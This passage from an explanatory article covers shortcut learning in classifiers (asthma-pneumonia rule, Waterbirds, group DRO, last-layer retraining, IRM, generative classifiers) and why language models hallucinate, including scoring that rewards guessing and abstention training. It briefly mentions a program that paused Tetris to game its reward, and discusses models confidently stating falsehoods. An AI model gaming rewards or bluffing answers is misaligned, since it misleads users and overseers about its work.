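where β is the number of people each infected person infects per day and *D* is how many days that person stays infectious. If β is 0.3 and *D* is 10, the rate is 0.2. If β is 0.7 and *D* is 2, the rate is also 0.2. The early case counts fit both versions equally well, so a fitting procedure could return either, depending on where it started. Yet in the first version 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second under 5%.

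The same thing happens in large networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other random choices in training. They averaged 75.9% on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's standard score was a poor predictor of how well it would do on the pixelated pictures. Among ten of the retinal networks, which also differed only in their seed, scores varied more on a camera type that was missing from training than on the ordinary test.

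The seed can also affect *which* shortcut a model uses. The researchers trained versions of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. All the versions agreed well with human ratings (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90). Each version then rated how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking", and did the same for other jobs. In some versions, the difference between the two ratings followed the real share of women in each job quite closely (a correlation of 0.7), but in others it did so much less (0.3). Simplicity bias narrows the range of rules that a network is likely to learn, but chance evidently still has a large effect on which ones it learns. A developer who retrains a model with the same code and data can't assume that it will pass a test in a new setting because the previous version did.

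### Predicting and intervening

People can also cause the shift by acting on a model's predictions. In the mid-1990s, a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. One of its methods produced rules that people could read. One of these rules alarmed the team because it assigned a *lower* risk of dying to patients with a history of asthma (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*).

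The rule was true of the patients in the data. Hospitals usually put asthmatics with pneumonia straight into intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But if a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, asthmatics would have missed the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl separates two kinds of question that are easy to confuse, those about seeing and those about doing. The first is how likely *y* is among the cases where *x* is observed, written P(*y* | *x*). The second is how likely *y* is if someone makes *x* happen, written P(*y* | do(*x*)). How likely a patient with a certain symptom is to have a disease is a question about seeing, while whether taking aspirin will cure a headache is a question about doing.

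Some invented numbers show how far apart the answers can be. Suppose 11% of pneumonia patients without asthma die. Of those with asthma, 5% die in intensive care, but 25% would die at home. If nearly all the asthmatics in the records went to intensive care, then

P(death | asthma) ≈ 5%

P(death | asthma, do(send home)) = 25%

A model trained on the records learns how asthmatics fare with intensive care, so it ranks them among the safest patients. The hospital needs to know how they would fare without it. The model would still do well on held-out records, because the asthmatics in those records also went to intensive care. Telling the model to ignore medically irrelevant details wouldn't help either, because asthma is highly relevant.

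Neural networks were the project's most accurate models. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature one visible weight. The team could have corrected the networks for asthma, but it decided not to use them on patients because it had no way to find out what similar patterns they had learned. That caution looks justified, since when Caruana and colleagues later fitted a readable model to the records of 14,199 patients, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. They suspect that the reason was again earlier and more aggressive care.

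According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, learning such a pattern is "not necessarily right or wrong". The pattern is useful to someone who only wants to forecast deaths under the present system of care, but it becomes dangerous when people use the forecast to decide who gets that care.

### The same failures in language models

Language models learn from such varied text that it is harder to say what counts as a new setting for them. One kind of shift occurs when a correlation that helped a model predict text in general is inappropriate for a particular task.

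*Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (Sakib, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) asked language models whether the social history section of a hospital note recorded current drug use, past drug use or neither. Among notes that recorded neither, Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, wrongly reported drug use in 66% of cases when the patient drank alcohol and 29% when the note gave no sign of drinking. Smoking had a similar effect. Drinking and drug use may well go together in the text the model learned from, and perhaps among patients too. But the task was to report what the note said, and a false entry about drugs can affect how doctors treat a patient.

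When the researchers deleted the mentions of alcohol, the error rate for drinkers fell from 66% to 55%. The mentions therefore influence the model, but they explain less than a third of the gap between the two groups, so the drinkers' notes must also differ in other ways that affect its answers. One difference may be the patient's sex, since the model made this mistake for 71% of male drinkers and 54% of female drinkers. Asking the model to reason step by step cut the error rate to 34% for drinkers and 7% for the others, but the drinkers' rate was then about five times the others' instead of about twice. All the models in the study were openly available, and newer systems may do better.

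Models can also use grammar as a shortcut. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) further trained existing language models on 21,606 examples of facts, such as which country a place is in or who wrote a book. Each kind of fact always had its own grammatical pattern. The wording was deliberately vague ("is generally understood to have a fundamental association with"), so that only the pattern, not the meaning, was correlated with the subject matter.

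The largest model, with 13 billion weights, completed 94% of the facts correctly in their usual pattern. When the researchers put the same facts into a pattern from another subject, it completed only 40% correctly, although the sentences still meant much the same. When they kept the usual pattern but replaced key words with their opposites, it still gave the original answer 93% of the time. Sentence structure mattered more than meaning in this experiment. But when they filled the usual pattern with random words, the model gave the original answer only 13% of the time, so the paper's opening example, in which a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", isn't typical of what these models did.

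The evidence is weaker for models the researchers didn't train themselves. GPT-4o's accuracy at judging the sentiment of tweets fell from 69% with familiar patterns to 36% with unfamiliar ones. But Shaib and colleagues couldn't confirm what OpenAI had trained it on, so they counted a pattern as familiar if the model got the original wording right. The "unfamiliar" patterns were therefore ones where it had already failed, and this way of sorting them caused some of the drop. The researchers also didn't test models that write out their reasoning before answering.

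In the fact experiment, the models had two clues that always went together and relied heavily on the wrong one. Another group of researchers asked whether they could predict which clue a model would use. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to separate code from prose, but all the code was in Spanish and all the prose was in English, so sorting by language would work just as well on the training data. When they then gave the model Spanish prose and English code, it sorted them by language.

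The researchers repeated this with 37 features of text, in 1,326 contests between two features. They could give each feature a single strength, like a chess rating, and the difference between two ratings predicted which feature the model would follow in 92% of pairs. Language was among the strongest features. Stating the intended feature in the prompt usually moved the model towards it, even when the model had been following the other one. People designed the experiments, and AI agents mostly carried them out. The researchers estimate around an 80% chance that their overall explanation is correct.

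The weakest features included whether a passage contained a false claim and whether a reply went along with a user's mistake. If that holds for other models, a developer who trains a classifier to catch lies could easily end up with one that detects something else the lies in its training examples had in common.

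## What makes a model rely on the intended rule instead?

At hospital A, the tag was a better guide than the shadow, so nobody could tell from that hospital's X-rays that it would be a worse one at hospital B. It became spurious only when someone decided to use the model there, and the training data doesn't include that decision. No method can therefore pick out the intended rule from the data alone. Someone has to add outside information, and the methods researchers have developed differ mainly in what information they require and how hard it is to get.

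### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset that later researchers have often used to compare such methods. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background:

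| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |

A rule that ignores the bird and goes by the background gets 95% of these images right, and every image in the last two groups wrong. Average accuracy hides this, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst. The test images include as many mismatched backgrounds as matching ones, which leaves enough of the rare cases to measure. (For the average, Sagawa and colleagues weight the groups back to their training shares.)

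A standard network, first trained on ordinary photographs and then on Waterbirds, reached 97.0% accuracy on average and 63.7% on its worst group.

### Training for the worst group

The simplest remedy is reweighting, which draws training examples equally often from all four groups. Each picture of a waterbird on land then comes up about 62 times as often as each picture of a landbird on land, and the background no longer predicts the type of bird. Worst-group accuracy rose to 88.0%, and the average fell to 95.1%.

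Equal shares don't guarantee equal accuracy, because some groups are harder than others. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also trained networks to minimise

max over groups *g* of (average loss on group *g*)

in place of the average over all images. This is called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. The training procedure keeps a share for each group, multiplies it by e^(step size × the group's loss), and rescales the shares so that they add up to 1. Suppose all four shares are 0.25, the step size is 0.5, and the losses are 0.1 and 0.2 for the matching groups, 0.8 for landbirds on water and 2.0 for waterbirds on land. After one update of all four, the share for waterbirds on land is 0.43. The network then changes its weights mostly to fix errors on that group, until its loss falls and another group takes over. This brought worst-group accuracy to 91.4%, with an average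 of 93.5%.

Group DRO failed at first with standard settings, because a large network can memorise 56 pictures. Ordinary training and group DRO both reached 100% accuracy on every group in the training images, so the worst group's training loss was close to zero and there was almost nothing left to improve. On test images, accuracy on the worst group was 60.0% with ordinary training and 76.9% with group DRO.

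So the researchers made memorising harder by raising the penalty on large weights to ten thousand times its usual strength. With the penalty alone, worst-group accuracy dropped to 21.3%, because an ordinary network that can't fit everything fails on the rarest cases first. With group DRO and the same penalty, worst-group accuracy was 84.6%. Accuracy on small groups was still lower for new images than for training images, so the researchers added a term proportional to 1/√*n* to each group's loss, where *n* is the group's size. The term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land, and adding it raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5%.

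Reweighting doesn't always work as well as group DRO. On a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, where models can use words like "never" as a shortcut to "contradiction", reweighting got 64.8% accuracy on the worst group, slightly below the 66.4% from ordinary training, while group DRO reached 77.7%.

The outside information here is a background label on every training image, and the knowledge that backgrounds are what to label. The labels can be rough. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on celebrity portraits, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was gender. They replaced the gender label with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the right labels and 37.8% with ordinary training.

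Average accuracy also falls, by 3.5 points on Waterbirds. A clue that works 95% of the time is useful, and a user whose birds always came in the same proportions as the training data would gain nothing by giving it up.

### Retraining the last layer

Group DRO changes the whole network, which may be more than the problem requires. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the type of bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%, but this rose to 94% when they showed it birds on plain grey, about what a network trained on such images achieved. The network had learned to recognise the birds but relied mostly on the background when one was present.

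The last layer of a classifier takes the features that the earlier layers have worked out and gives each one a weight, as in the cow-and-camel example. Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that the fault lay largely in these weights. Their method has four steps:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way on all the training data.
2. Collect a smaller set of images that the network has not trained on, with equal numbers from each group.
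3. Throw away the last layer and keep everything else fixed.
4. Train a new last layer on the balanced set, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, and the average fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The retraining takes minutes, and only the balanced set needs group labels. (The starting figure of 74.9% is well above the 63.7% that Sagawa and colleagues got from ordinary training of the same type of network. Differences of a few points between papers therefore mean little.)

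This seems to contradict gradient starvation, in which a strong feature prevents the network from learning a weaker one. But the Waterbirds network had already learned useful features for birds from ordinary photographs before it saw any misleading backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues ran a better test by training networks from scratch on pictures with a digit in one half and a vehicle in the other. When the digit matched the label 99% of the time, a new last layer could recover the vehicle almost as well as a network trained on vehicles alone. When the digit matched every time, it couldn't, although it could still recover easier features such as items of clothing. Evidently, a few exceptions in the training data greatly affect what the earlier layers learn, even if the finished network gets those exceptions wrong.

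A network's reliance on a shortcut depends on its earlier layers as well as its last one. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) divided networks into six blocks of layers and trained some blocks on images with a shortcut and others on clean images, where the shortcut was useless. On Waterbirds, training every block on the shortcut images raised one network's error rate on clean images from 2.1% to 18.2%. Training only the last layer on clean images removed between 67% and 80% of the extra errors, depending on the type of network, which fits with Kirichenko's success. But training the last layer on shortcut images and all the earlier layers on clean ones removed almost all the extra errors. A last layer trained on misleading backgrounds does little harm unless the earlier layers have made the background prominent.

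Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shortcuts are spread through the network. Earlier blocks contribute mostly by picking up the spurious feature, and later blocks by losing the features that would work on clean images. The pattern also depends on the shortcut, as networks picked up a watermark in fairly early blocks and gender in late ones. A repair aimed at one layer will therefore work better for some shortcuts than for others.

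### Looking for what stays the same

People can label backgrounds only if they suspect that the background matters. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method for which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced their cows and camels example, instead needs training data from several environments, such as different hospitals or years, and a record of which environment each example came from. It looks for features that relate to the label in the same way in every environment. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) gives the condition precisely: a single classifier built on the chosen features must perform at least as well in every environment as any other classifier built on those features.

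Suppose two field stations photograph birds. The background matches the bird 95% of the time at one station and 75% at the other, while the bird's shape indicates the right kind of bird 90% of the time at both. The arithmetic used for the hospital tag gives the background a best weight of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 at the first station and ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 at the second. The best weight for shape is 2.20 at both. No single classifier that uses the background can be the best at both stations, so IRM discards the background and keeps the shape, without anyone having to identify the background as unreliable beforehand.

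In Arjovsky and colleagues' test, the link between a digit's colour and its label was stronger in one training environment than in the other. A model trained with invariant risk minimization (IRM) relied on the digit's shape and did better in a new environment than a model trained the ordinary way.

Later work found that this depends heavily on having enough environments. With only one, every feature trivially has the same best weight in all environments, and each further environment rules out only some of the unreliable combinations. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that, for linear models, IRM needs more environments than the unreliable features have dimensions, so if there are ten such dimensions, ten hospitals aren't enough. With too few environments, there is a classifier that uses only unreliable features and has a lower training loss than the best reliable one.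 The paper also shows that for non-linear models, which include ordinary neural networks, IRM fails unless the training environments roughly cover all the environments the model might meet, and with that much coverage ordinary training would do about as well.

Another problem is that more than one rule can pass the test. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that the stable rule with the lowest training loss may still do badly in a new environment. In the COVID-19 X-rays, for example, IRM would not rule out the patient's sex as a clue if it was correlated with the diagnosis to the same degree in both collections.

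### Modelling the whole picture

A classifier normally learns the probability of the label given the image, P(*y* | *x*). A generative classifier instead learns P(*x* | *y*), the probability of the image given each label, such as waterbird or landbird. It then classifies the image using Bayes' rule, by which P(*y* | *x*) is proportional to P(*x* | *y*) × P(*y*).

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, classified pictures with a model that generates images by removing noise. They added noise to each picture and had the model remove it twice, once on the assumption that the picture showed a waterbird and once on the assumption that it showed a landbird. They chose the class that gave the more accurate restoration. For text, they put each class's marker in front of a passage in turn and compared how well a small language model predicted the passage.

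Once the background gives an ordinary classifier the right answer, it has no errors left to learn from. A generative classifier keeps learning because it has to predict the whole image, including the beak and feet as well as the water, and it can always predict that image a little better. Li and colleagues measured the gradients while training both kinds of classifier on a collection of online comments. On the examples where the shortcut worked, the ordinary classifier's gradients soon vanished, but the generative classifier's did not.

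A model can learn a feature without relying on it, so they used an artificial task to study how much weight models give each feature. The intended feature varied little within each class, and the shortcut was right 90% of the time. A simple generative method gave the shortcut almost no weight after 16 examples, while logistic regression gave it significant weight until it had thousands. But when they made the intended feature four times as variable, the generative method did worse than logistic regression, with and without the shift. The generative method gives more weight to the features that go with the label most consistently. This helps when the intended feature is one of these consistent features, which the method assumes instead of using group labels.

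On Waterbirds, the generative classifier's accuracy was 96.8% on average and 79.4% on the worst group, compared with 88.8% and 32.2% for an ordinary classifier. All these networks were trained from scratch, which is probably why even the generative classifier's worst-group accuracy is below group DRO's 91.4%. Li and colleagues got the best results under distribution shift on all five of their datasets, including tissue slides from a hospital not in the training data (90.8%, compared with 78.3%).

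On the online comments, accuracy on the worst group rose from 53.3% to 61.4%, but average accuracy fell from 90.6% to 79.8%. Classifying an image also takes many passes through a large model for every possible label, an amount of computation that Li and colleagues call "impractically high" at present. Training a classifier to predict text does not help by itself. When they placed the class marker at the end of each comment, so that the model learned to predict the words without knowing the class, worst-group accuracy was no better than for an ordinary classifier.

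### When there are only eight exceptions

Waterbirds is an easy test in one respect, because its creators knew the shortcut and supplied plenty of exceptions to it for choosing the settings. Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods in harder conditions. Most of their datasets had 800 training images, including eight from each mismatched group, and 200 images for choosing settings, including two from each mismatched group.

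Group DRO and last-layer retraining usually gave modest improvements. In portraits where a watermark's opacity was correlated with smiling, the average accuracy across the four groups was 51.3% before correction, 56.3% after group DRO and 57.5% after last-layer retraining. Counterfactual knowledge distillation reached 79.6%. This method uses an image generator to alter each picture until the classifier changes its answer, then asks a teacher whether the right answer has changed too. If only the watermark has changed, the altered picture is added to the training data with its old label, as an exception to the correlation.

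This method had the highest average in six of nine comparisons. It comes from earlier work by Bender, though, and it used far more outside information than the other methods. Its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a model trained on balanced data, and it assessed four altered versions of every image. Last-layer retraining was also at a disadvantage because, to keep the comparison equal, it had to reuse 32 training images. The network had usually memorised these, so there was little error left to correct. But on a medical dataset with 93 images per group, last-layer retraining raised average group accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%, close to the best result of 83.9%.

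Delzer and Bender also tried to do without ready-made group labels by making a heat map of the parts of each image that influenced the classifier, then grouping similar maps. This worked well when the shortcut was the brightness of a plain background. For the watermark, as few as 20% of the images assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there, and for gender the technique found no usable groups. On some tissue slides, it picked out a black bar across a few images and missed the difference in colour between hospitals. Even the good groupings mostly came from a person looking at plots and drawing boundaries by hand.

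With two examples per rare group, the choice of settings depended partly on luck. For one correction method, the setting that scored best on these examples did worse on the large test set than others that had been tried.

### More data, and more varied data

Since exceptions are so valuable, the obvious step is to collect more of them. Li and colleagues say that, before their own work, the only approach that had made significant progress was widening the training data until "everything becomes in-distribution", meaning that hardly anything the model encounters is new. Results on Waterbirds also suggest that broader data helps. Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 32.2% from scratch, but 63.7% and 74.9% for networks first trained on a large collection of everyday photographs. The experiments differed in other ways too, so earlier training may not explain the whole gap. When Li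 and colleagues tried larger ordinary classifiers on the same images, accuracy did not improve.

Variety helps by breaking up accidental correlations, but only if the new data contain exceptions to them. More images with the same watermarks can make a shortcut stronger, as the compression account predicts. Even a large and varied collection leaves some correlations in place. Kirichenko and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs, and fitted a new last layer for nine broad classes of object. Wrong backgrounds still lowered its accuracy, from 92% when the object stood on a black background to 86% when it stood on a background from a random other picture.

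Recent large models show the same mixture. One that Şirin and colleagues tested on textures largely avoided the shortcut. But a patient's drinking still affected what Llama-3.1-70B reported about drugs, even though the model had been trained on an enormous range of text. More text of the same kind might not fix this, because if the correlation holds in most of what people write, it will also appear in a larger sample.

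Group DRO needs a list of the groups that matter, and nobody can write one for a model that answers questions on any subject. But a user can state the intended rule to a language model, a form of outside information that an image classifier can't take. Stating the rule usually helped in the experiments that set pairs of text features against each other. Post-training supplies such information on a larger scale through examples, ratings and rewards. A reward might, for instance, give credit for answering "I don't know" instead of guessing. But rewards can also have shortcuts, as the program that paused Tetris showed.

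## Why do language models state falsehoods fluently and with confidence?

Language models don't always say "I don't know" when they have no better answer, which is why developers need to reward that response. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) describe how three chatbots answered the question "What does PGGB stand for?" in November 2025. The correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude named an investment fund whose initials didn't match.

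A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model states as fact. All three answers were hallucinations, but their English was good because spelling and grammar are much easier to learn from text than the meaning of PGGB. Every page of the training data contains examples of how to build a sentence, but a particular fact may appear on one page or none. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares this to sorting photographs of pets. With enough examples, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no number of examples will teach it to work out a pet's birthday from its picture.

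The way a model writes also hides its uncertainty. Suppose it has no information about a woman's birthday and gives each day of the year a probability of 1/365. The program picks a day and writes "She was born on 4 March." The sentence doesn't show that the probability was 1/365, and it sounds certain because the documents the model learned from give birthdays without hedging.

### From writing statements to judging them

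Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining leads to errors of this kind even if the training text contains no falsehoods. They do it by turning a language model into a classifier. Take all the plausible statements on some subject and divide them into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors, with |*V*| and |*E*| members. The classifier calls a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, and otherwise calls it an error. Its test consists half of valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in text, and half of errors drawn at random. Theorem 1 is then

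err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here err is the probability that a statement the model writes is false, and err_iiv is the share of the test that the classifier gets wrong ("iiv" is short for "is it valid"). The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cutoff and how often those statements occur in real text.

An invented example illustrates the theorem. A thousand people come up equally often in conversation, and every statement has the form "X was born on such a date". That makes 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. The model has learned the birthdays of 800 people and has no information about the other 200, so it spreads their share of the probability evenly over all 365 dates.

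When used as a classifier, the model gives each true statement about the 800 a probability of 1/1,000, well above the cutoff of 1/364,000. Every statement about the other 200 gets 1/365,000, just below the cutoff, so the classifier rejects the true ones along with the false. It therefore misclassifies a fifth of the true statements in the test and none of the false ones. Since true statements make up half the test, err_iiv is 10%. With δ at zero, the theorem gives a minimum error rate of 20% − 0.3%, or 19.7%. The actual rate is 19.9%, because a fifth of the model's statements are about the 200, and 364 out of 365 of those give the wrong date.

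The doubling comes from the make-up of the test. A false statement above the cutoff counts for 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model writes it with probability above 1/|*E*|, at least twice as much. The model writes true statements below the cutoff too rarely. If δ is zero, the missing probability must have gone to other statements below the cutoff, nearly all of which are false. The term |*V*|/|*E*| accounts for the few that are true.

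### Facts that appear once

We can estimate how many birthdays are missing from a model's training text without having a list of them. Suppose we remove one mention of a birthday at random and look for the same birthday in the rest of the text. We will fail to find it only if that birthday appeared exactly once, so the share of mentions whose birthday appears only once is a good estimate of how often the next birthday to come up will be new. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and Kalai and colleagues use it to show that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

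The bound concerns facts that are missing from the training data. A model could memorise every fact that appears there only once and the bound would still hold, because these one-off facts only indicate how many others are missing. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, treats the missing birthdays as if someone chose them at random after training had finished, so no training method can do better than chance on them.

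The full bound for a set of arbitrary facts is

err ≥ sr − 2/min|*E*_c| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where sr is the share of one-offs, min|*E*_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays) and *N* is the number of training examples. It holds with a probability of at least 99%. With sr at 20% and δ at zero, a hundred million examples guarantee an error rate of about 18%, but a million guarantee only about 8%. So "at least 20%" is a fair summary only for very large collections. It also assumes that people ask about each birthday as often as it comes up in the training text. Users who are more curious about obscure people will see more errors.

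For facts that appear many times in the training data, such as the capitals of countries, sr is close to zero, so the bound does not guarantee any errors. In practice, models rarely get capitals wrong.

Some hallucinations have a different cause. Books and articles are usually mentioned several times in training data, yet models have often made up references to them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, reports that DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK. Models receive that word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes its letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and found the single D.

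### Why a calibrated model still makes errors

A model is calibrated if the probabilities it assigns to its answers match how often those answers are right. Similarly, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. The δ in the theorem measures a weak form of calibration, at a single cutoff.

Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. Suppose a model gives 85% of its probability to statements above the cutoff, but these make up only 80% of real text. Slightly scaling down the probabilities of these statements would lower the loss, so training has not reached a minimum. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the rate at which such a rescaling changes the loss. Tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this account, since the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

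A calibrated model can still state falsehoods. The model with 200 missing birthdays is perfectly calibrated, because it gives each date a probability of 1/365 and each is right one time in 365. But it has to write something, and pretraining rewards it for writing what a document would contain. If documents always give a date, spreading the probability over 365 dates produces a loss of 5.9, while moving 99% of it to "I don't know" would raise the loss to 10.5. Adding documents that contain "I don't know" doesn't solve this, because a calibrated model then abstains about as often as the documents do, regardless of what the model itself has failed to learn.

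### Exams that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to decline to answer, but according to Kalai and colleagues, the usual scoring discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so guessing is the best policy however unsure the model is. Of ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The marking guide for the tenth, WildBench, may give "I don't know" a lower score than a fair answer containing made-up facts.

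They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. O4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, even though it made almost four times as many errors. When both models were told to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, at 21.8% to 20.2%, so it had been abstaining on some questions it could have answered correctly.

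The weakest part of this argument is the claim that tests shape training. Kalai and colleagues reason that developers choose data, designs and methods by their effect on test scores, which is plausible, but they don't trace any model's hallucinations to a leaderboard. OpenAI, where three of the four authors work or used to work, writes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Developers can also ignore the incentive. GPT-5-mini abstained on most of SimpleQA although the common tests gave no credit for abstaining.

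### Stating the price of an error

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is old in school exams: take marks off for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*. If *p* is the probability that an answer is right, giving it earns on average

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

This is above zero when *p*(1 + *L*) > *L*, so answering pays only if

*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*)

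With *L* = 3, the threshold is 75%. An answer that is 80% likely to be right scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 on average, while one that is 70% likely to be right scores −0.2. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so always guessing is again the best strategy.

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use. A wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than one about the load limit of a lift. So they also want each question to include its scoring rules, which they call an open rubric. A model could then guess when guessing is harmless and otherwise decline to answer.

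They tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models of early 2026, and added a simple check against hallucination. The model answers twice, then judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. This table gives average scores without the check and with it:

| Model | Scoring not stated, *L* = 0 | Scoring stated, *L* = 0 | Scoring stated, *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
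| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's result under ordinary scoring, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. But it helps every time when the scoring is stated. The comparison at *L* = 0 is a little generous because the researchers used a different check there, one that picks the better of the two answers. They made this change because abstaining is pointless at *L* = 0.

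Raising the stated penalty made the models abstain more in all cases except one, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions. At *L* = 3, the instructions made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence, but a negative score means that more than a quarter of each model's answers were wrong. The models badly overestimated how often they were right.

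Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely attach a penalty for wrong answers to their questions. A model that behaves well when the prompt states the penalty may therefore still guess in ordinary conversation. Their scoring also doesn't account for hedged answers such as "I'm not sure, but I would guess 1847", which are often the most useful.

### The choice between answering and abstaining

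Part of the explanation may lie in how a model chooses between answering and abstaining. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten openly available models with 3 to 14 billion weights. They used questions with no definite answer, questions about passages that didn't contain the answer, and multi-step questions with a necessary document removed, along with answerable questions for comparison. Before a model writes anything, it scores every possible first token. The researchers calculated a margin by subtracting the best score among tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unsure", from the best score among all the others. A positive margin means the model is about to answer, and the margin's sign matched what the model did 97.6% of the time.

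The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions. If one picks an answerable and an unanswerable question at random, the answerable one has the higher margin 81% of the time on average. Yet the margin was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in one model to 41% in another. So the models were often registering that something was wrong with a question and answering it anyway. (What else a model's internal activity reveals about truth is a larger subject.)

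To find where the choice between answering and abstaining happens, the researchers tested which parts of each network they could switch off without disturbing the margin. About 5% of the parts mattered in a typical model. Those that promote answering tend to be in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining tend to come late, with most of their effect in the last fifth of the network. By then the push towards answering has built up, and the correction is often too weak to reverse it. Moderately strengthening the late parts cut answers to unanswerable questions by about a third, but it also raised needless abstentions from 32% to 42%. Even extreme strengthening didn't eliminate unwarranted answers.

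The parts that favour answering also appear to help separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones, since removing them made models answer *more* often. A small separate classifier that read the same parts made the right choice 81% of the time, 12 percentage points more than the models did, which suggests that the models had much of the necessary information but didn't use it. The study covers only questions that have no available answer. Errors where an answer exists but the model has the wrong one, such as a wrong birthday for a real person, may arise differently.

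### Training models to abstain

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, put a price on errors during training itself. They used reinforcement learning on medical exam questions with four options, plus a fifth, "I don't know". A right answer earned 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention an amount *r*, which they varied. By the same reasoning as before, answering pays when *p* − (1 − *p*) > *r*, which means when *p* is above (1 + *r*)/2. The table gives this threshold and the results for two small models, Granite with 2 billion weights and Qwen with 4 billion, as percentages right, wrong and abstained:

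| *r* | Threshold | Granite | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

At *r* = −0.5 the threshold equals the chance of a blind guess among four options, so abstaining never pays, and neither model abstained.

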